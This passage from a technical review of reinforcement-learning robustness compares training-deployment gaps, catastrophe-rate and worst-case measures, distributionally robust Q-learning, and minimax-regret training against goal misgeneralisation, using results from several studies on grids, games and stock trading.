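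The prediction about shift also has a problem, because the gap can widen as slips become more frequent in training even if the agent behaves no worse in deployment. For example, a policy that always follows the cliff edge is optimal in deployment, where there are no slips. If it also trained without slips, its loss is zero in both environments, and so is the gap. If it trained with 10% slips, its deployment loss is still zero, but in training it does more than 25 points worse than the detour, so the gap is wider.

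In the appendix of the later version, Qian and colleagues write that the gap correlates *negatively* with environment shift, which contradicts their prediction. This is probably a drafting error. In the first version, the corresponding sentence was about rationality, which does fall as the gap grows, and the text described the relation between the gap and environment shift as positive.

### What a small grid can and cannot establish

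Grids are especially useful because their true values are known. Researchers can check all 37 usable cells of Cliff Walking, find every one in which the trained agent would make a mistake, and calculate exactly how many points each mistake loses. They can also calculate how many points a perfectly trained agent would lose because of the shift, as in the 2-point example. In an Atari game or on a real robot, nobody knows the best possible score, so a low score in deployment might mean that the agent learned badly or that the new conditions are harder.

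Results from such grids may not apply to larger problems. In a related study, *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) used a software library called Pharos to examine whether an environment's difficulty, calculated from its table of states and transitions, predicts how hard it will be for a DQN.

The experiments used four families of environments. Plain grids and "frozen lake" grids, which have holes to avoid, had fewer than 100 states, while versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout had millions. In each environment, one DQN was trained on a short list of numbers describing the state and another on an image. The states, actions and rewards were identical, so any difference in performance came from the form of the input and the type of network needed to process it.

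They then tried to use three measures of difficulty to predict each agent's *regret*, the reward it lost during training compared with optimal behaviour. The first was the *diameter*, the number of steps needed to travel between the two states hardest to connect. The second reflected how much value an agent loses by choosing a wrong action, since smaller losses are harder to detect. The third, the *effective horizon*, comes from earlier work linking theory to deep reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the variation in regret that the predictions explained.

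| Agents and environments | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| All together | 9% |
| All with numerical input | 60% |
| All with image input | 30% |
| Frozen lake | 96% |
| Breakout | 92% |
| Freeway | 67% |
| Plain grids | 42% |

The high figures for single families are less impressive than they look, because each family had its own fitted formula, which also included the type of input. In Freeway, the type of input was the only significant factor. Images made learning harder in the plain grids but easier in Freeway and Breakout. Conserva and colleagues conclude that the form of the input often matters more than the difficulty of the underlying table.

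Frozen lake is the family most like Cliff Walking. Both are small grids where mistakes have serious consequences, and in frozen lake the calculated difficulty predicted regret very well whatever the input. A defence that reliably reduced learning error in Qian and colleagues' Cliff Walking tests might well do so in similar grids. But L2 and the two kinds of normalisation all affect how a network processes its input, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit when the input is a camera image.

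Conserva and colleagues' study did not involve environment shift, so it bears on only one part of the rational risk gap, learning error, though this part dominates in Qian and colleagues' experiment. The study mostly used DQNs, but a repetition with PPO gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two algorithms' performance, so the pattern is probably not specific to DQNs.

### A stronger version of the experiment

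A better test could reuse the same grids and much of the code. The most important change would be to vary the slip probability separately in training and deployment. The table shows what a perfectly trained, memoryless agent would lose in Cliff Walking, as a baseline for judging real agents.

| Slips in training | Slips in deployment | Loss due to the shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
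| None | 10% | More than 25 points |
| 10% | None | 2 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0–20%, redrawn each episode | 10% | Close to 0 |

Training without slips and deploying with them is the case that matters most for safety. The defences should also differ most here, because only randomisation would expose the agent to falls during training. If a regularised agent trained without slips still avoided the edge, that would be strong evidence that regularisation does more than improve learning.

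The last two rows would test randomisation fairly, because the average slip probability is the same in both and only its variation differs. A plain DQN should do about equally well in both. A recurrent network, which can adapt within an episode, might do better after training on the range, particularly if the slip probability in deployment also varied between episodes.

The test should use more runs. With the variation seen in Taxi, about a dozen runs per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the reported one at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 45. Researchers should choose the L2 strength on one set of runs, with zero among the options, and measure its effect on another. They should also continue training until the plain DQN gets close to the optimum. Otherwise, a defence could look effective only because it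 helps an agent that has not finished learning.

Experimenters should report the training loss, the deployment loss and the number of falls in deployment separately for each run, because an agent could have a gap of 150 whether it never falls or often does. Repeating the whole test with three types of input (coordinates, a separate input for each cell, and images) would show whether the benefit of a regulariser depends on how the agent perceives the grid. For example, the abrupt change in value at the end of the cliff should be harder to learn from coordinates than from a separate input for each cell, because neighbouring cells have similar coordinates.

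## Average score, worst case and catastrophic failure

The gap between training and deployment is the difference between two average scores, and an average can improve while catastrophic failures become more common. To find out whether a defence makes an agent safer, developers have to measure the agent's failures in deployment directly.

### Four measures of a policy

The *mean return* is the average return over all episodes. The *worst-case return* can mean the lowest return in any single episode, or the lowest mean return in any of a set of environments. Methods that train for the worst case normally use the second meaning. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean return of the worst few per cent of episodes, so CVaR at 5% averages the worst five in every hundred. The *catastrophe rate* is the share of episodes that include a particular kind of disaster, which the developers must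 define in advance.

On the cliff grid, the edge path and the detour have the same mean return when the slip probability is about 0.8%, but they differ clearly on two of the other measures.

| Measure | Edge path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | about −15 | about −15 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | about −60 | about −21 |
| Episodes with a fall | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Worst possible episode | no limit | no limit |

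The worst possible episode doesn't distinguish the two routes, because a very unlucky agent can keep falling on either. CVaR depends on the percentage of episodes chosen. Averaging over the worst half instead of the worst 5% would shrink the difference between the routes from about 39 points to about 2.

The next table compares three invented agents on the same grid, with some randomness in deployment.

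| Agent | Training score | Deployment score | Gap | Deployment episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wanders in deployment but never falls | −13 | −23 | 10 | 0% |
| B: takes the best route but sometimes falls | −13 | −17 | 4 | 4% |
| C: also wanders in training | −20 | −23 | 3 | 0% |

Replacing A with B more than halves the gap, but the agent then falls once in every 25 episodes. Replacing A with C shrinks the gap further and changes nothing in deployment, because C does worse than A only in training. The rational risk gap can mislead in both ways too, since it is a difference between averages.

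Measuring the rate of rare catastrophes takes many episodes. If an agent completes 100 test episodes without a catastrophe, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe.

### Deep Q-networks among lava

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted catastrophes separately from other failures. Their agents moved around 5-by-5 grids with one goal cell and one lava cell. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for touching the lava, and scored zero if it ran out of time after 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent could see only nearby cells and had to uncover the map as it moved.

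If an agent scores 1 for solving a grid, 0 for timing out and −1 for entering the lava, its mean return is the share of grids solved minus the share that end in lava. An agent that solves 80% of grids and times out in the rest averages 0.8, and so does one that solves 90% and enters the lava in the rest. Kenton and colleagues regarded a timeout as acceptable and a step into the lava as unacceptable, so they reported the two shares separately.

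Plain DQNs still entered the lava in new grids after training on as many as 1,000 others. Several changes reduced these catastrophes significantly, including dropout, which Farebrother and colleagues combined with L2, and an *ensemble*, which averages the action values of nine separately trained DQNs. In one grid, a single member would have stepped into the lava, but the average of all nine avoided it.

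A third method added a *blocker*, a second network trained to recognise actions that lead straight into lava. If the blocker rejected the DQN's preferred action, the agent tried the next best. With more than 100 training grids, the DQN with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN but solved fewer grids, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe actions.

These methods did not help in a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues trained PPO agents on between 10 and 200 levels. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes, and agents with dropout did worse than the baseline. The likely reason is that a CoinRun agent commits to a fall when it jumps, several steps before it lands, whereas in the grids the fatal action comes immediately before the lava.

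After training on 10 levels, disagreement among the five agents' value estimates still helped to predict a catastrophe one step ahead, so an agent could use it to call for human help. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. A warning one step ahead may also come too late if the agent is already in mid-air.

The grids and levels differed only in their layout, so these tests did not cover changed dynamics. In the later experiments, Zwetsloot's crash counts and Cha and colleagues' fall counts are measures of the same kind.

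### Rankings that depend on what shifts

Even a good measure of risk covers only the shifts that developers test. Wibowo and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly) on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. After 250 episodes, they changed one of the five components in their taxonomy and let the agents keep learning for another 150 episodes. The table gives the success rate over the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs.

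| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Starting state: agents start on a different side | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Observation: the agent's view moves by one cell in each direction | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Dynamics: the obstacles start moving | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Reward: smaller prizes and penalties, costlier steps | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| Implementation: rounded action scores | 77% | 78% | 83% |

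DQN performed best with moving obstacles but worst with a new starting side or a displaced view. If only one component had been tested, any of the three algorithms could have ranked first, depending on the component. Some of the differences are small, and results varied widely between runs, but the reversal between the observation and dynamics rows is large.

The table shows how well the agents had adapted by the end, not how well they transferred without further learning. Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate effect of each change, but they calculate it from a moving average over 50 episodes, which a single episode can change by at most 2 percentage points. DQN's success rate fell by exactly 2 points after the change of starting side, so its first episode must have failed in all five runs. The success rate also leaves out how often agents hit obstacles, which a safety test would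 need to measure. The reward change cut the collision penalty from the equivalent of 100,000 steps to the equivalent of ten.

Results can differ just as much between two shifts of the same component. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of driving agents that did no further learning. Their taxonomy treats both mildly altered weather and new road layouts as changes to the starting state. One method, SVEA, scored about 8% higher in the altered weather than in training, but lost about 96% of its training score on the new layouts.

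*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing agents under disturbance, with more than 60 tasks, mostly in robotics and control. It can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions as well as the environment. The disturbances can be random noise, attacks by an adversary, changes to the robot's own body or changes in its surroundings. They can act at every step or only occasionally, and during training or only in testing.

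Standard agents lost performance quickly as disturbances grew, especially if they had trained without any. On a two-legged running task, PPO scored 5,751 without noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its observations cut the score to 901, while adding the same amount to its actions cut it to 3,790. These drops are not directly comparable, because 0.1 may be a much larger disturbance to a sensor than to a motor.

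An agent that passes a test with random noise may still fail when the disturbances come in a particularly harmful pattern. When Gu and colleagues had a language model choose the false observations, PPO's performance fell further than it did with uniform random noise from the same range.

### Training a deep Q-network for the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over many environments. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, instead train a DQN for the worst dynamics within a set distance of the training dynamics. The values satisfy

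$$Q(s,a)=\min_{P}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where the minimum covers every distribution $P$ of next states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. They use the *Sinkhorn distance*, which is the Wasserstein distance plus an entropy term with weight $\delta$. The extra term makes the calculation tractable and keeps the worst case from concentrating on a few states.

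The algorithm changes only the targets of an ordinary DQN:

1. Take a stored transition and generate many candidate next states, in addition to the one that really followed.
2. Value each candidate as its reward plus the discounted value that the target network gives it.
3. Combine these values into one target, giving the most weight to candidates that are both bad and close to the real next state.
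4. Train the network towards that target.

When $\delta$ is close to zero, the target for a transition that ended in state $s'$ is approximately

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\min_{y}\big[F(y)+\lambda\lVert s'-y\rVert\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $F(y)$ is the value of candidate $y$ from step 2, and $\lambda$ acts as a price on distance.

Suppose an agent on a slip-free cliff grid steps along the edge to a cell with $F=-10$, and the cliff cell directly below has $F=-113$. With $\varepsilon=0.025$ cells, the best $\lambda$ is 103 and the target is $-10-103\times0.025$, or about −12.6. The step would have the same value if it ended in a fall 2.5% of the time, which is the risk when the slip probability is 10%. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the edge without any slips in training.

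An ordinary DQN uses only the rewards it has received, but the robust version also needs the rewards for states it did not reach. For example, someone has to specify that landing on the cliff subtracts 100 points.

The robust agent can also be too cautious, because its worst case may include jumps that no slip could cause. With the same $\varepsilon$, a step along the row above the brink could end on the cliff 1.25% of the time, and a step along the top row 0.83% of the time. The robust agent would therefore take the 17-move route along the top, although the 15-move detour is better under real 10% slips.

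Lu and colleagues prove that the exact version of this calculation converges, but they do not prove this for the neural-network version. Their algorithm also chooses $\lambda$ separately for each transition, which generally makes the targets somewhat higher than the true worst case. In their stock-market experiment, they found that this error was small compared with the allowance for bad outcomes.

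They first tested the method on a gambling game in which the agent bets on whether a number between 0 and 1 will rise or fall. A multiplier makes losses larger than gains. For each game, they estimated the dynamics from only five samples, trained both agents on that estimate, and tested them on the true dynamics. The table gives the average reward per step over 100 games and the 5th percentile, meaning that only the worst five games scored lower.

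| Loss multiplier | Mean, DQN | Mean, robust DQN | 5th percentile, DQN | 5th percentile, robust DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.047 | −0.110 | 0.015 |
| 10 | −0.009 | 0.031 | −0.257 | 0.009 |

When gains and losses counted equally, caution only reduced the robust agent's earnings. When losses counted more, the robust agent did better than the ordinary DQN both on average and in the bad games. Doubling $\varepsilon$ from the value used here lowered the robust agent's mean at a loss multiplier of 5 from 0.047 to 0.027, which was less than the ordinary DQN earned.

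### A smaller gap on the stock market

In the second experiment, agents learned to trade the S&P 500 index in a simulator fitted to past prices, then traded on real prices from 2021 to 2025. They could hold the index or bet against it. The table shows average yearly log returns over five training runs, and the largest drop from a peak in the real market. Both robust agents used the smallest $\delta$ tested.

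| Agent | Simulator | Real market | Gap | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the index | 0.101 | 0.123 | −0.022 | 25.4% |
| DQN | 0.231 | 0.079 | 0.152 | 17.7% |
| Robust DQN, $\varepsilon=0.002$ | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 11.7% |
| Robust DQN, $\varepsilon=0.003$ | 0.138 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 10.8% |

The more cautious robust agent has less than half the DQN's gap, but only because it earned much less in the simulator. It also earned slightly less in the real market. Its advantage is its smaller drop, which the gap does not measure. All five robust settings that Lu and colleagues tested had smaller drops than the DQN, although the evidence covers only one five-year historical period.

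Every agent earned less than an investor who held the index. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a shift that robustness "cannot fix". The real market grew faster than the simulated one, so agents trained in the simulator invested too little. An agent that prepares for a market worse than the simulated one invests even less.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also hard. In a third experiment, with five individual shares and a related algorithm for continuous actions, the agents with small $\varepsilon$ earned the most in the simulator (0.230 and 0.233) and the least in the real market (0.061 and 0.051). Those with large $\varepsilon$ earned 0.098 to 0.113 in the simulator and 0.113 to 0.124 in the market. Developers who chose $\varepsilon$ by simulated return would have picked one of the worst settings for the real market.

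### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also fail without losing any skill. In CoinRun, the coin is to the right of the start, so an agent that has learned to run right can earn as much as one that has learned to look for the coin. They behave differently only when the coin is somewhere else. The agent that learned to run right then still jumps the obstacles skilfully but runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues introduced the term *goal misgeneralisation* for such failures in 2022.

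*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when training allows this to happen. Its example is a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training mazes. A maze is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal.

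Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training. Training seldom finds the optimum, so developers may well accept such a policy. But if going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere lowers the return by more than 0.8, the mouse loses more than 0.72 on average in deployment.

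Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result for training that maximises average return over a fixed distribution, which includes ordinary domain randomisation. If the share of training environments that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal is no larger than the shortfall in average return that developers tolerate, then some policy they would accept pursues the proxy goal in deployment. The theorem does not show that training is likely to find such a policy.

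Randomising the dynamics does not necessarily prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, varying the slip probability makes the mouse better at reaching the corner but gives it no evidence that the corner is the wrong goal. Its score may not drop in any test of new dynamics, so the gap between training and test scores would not reveal the problem.

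Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy to minimise its largest *regret*, which is how far its return in an environment falls below the best possible return there. An adversary chooses the training environments where regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing environments where the cheese is away from the corner.

If the agent can see which environment it is in, one policy can act optimally in every environment, with zero regret. A policy within 0.01 of this ideal has a regret of at most 0.01 in each one, and therefore in any mixture of them. This rules out the corner-seeking mouse, whose regret exceeds 0.8 in some mazes.

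Training to maximise the lowest return does not give the same guarantee. Suppose the cheese is walled off in one maze, so every policy scores zero there. The worst-case return is then zero whatever the mouse does elsewhere, and the adversary can keep choosing that maze, where the mouse learns nothing. Training to minimise the highest regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better in that maze, so the regret there is zero.

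In experiments on computer-generated grids, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they did not always find a policy with low regret everywhere.

The guarantee covers only environments that the adversary can create, and it requires a reward that is correct in all of them. If the simulator cannot move the cheese, or the developers reward the mouse for reaching the corner, minimising regret will not teach it to look for the cheese.
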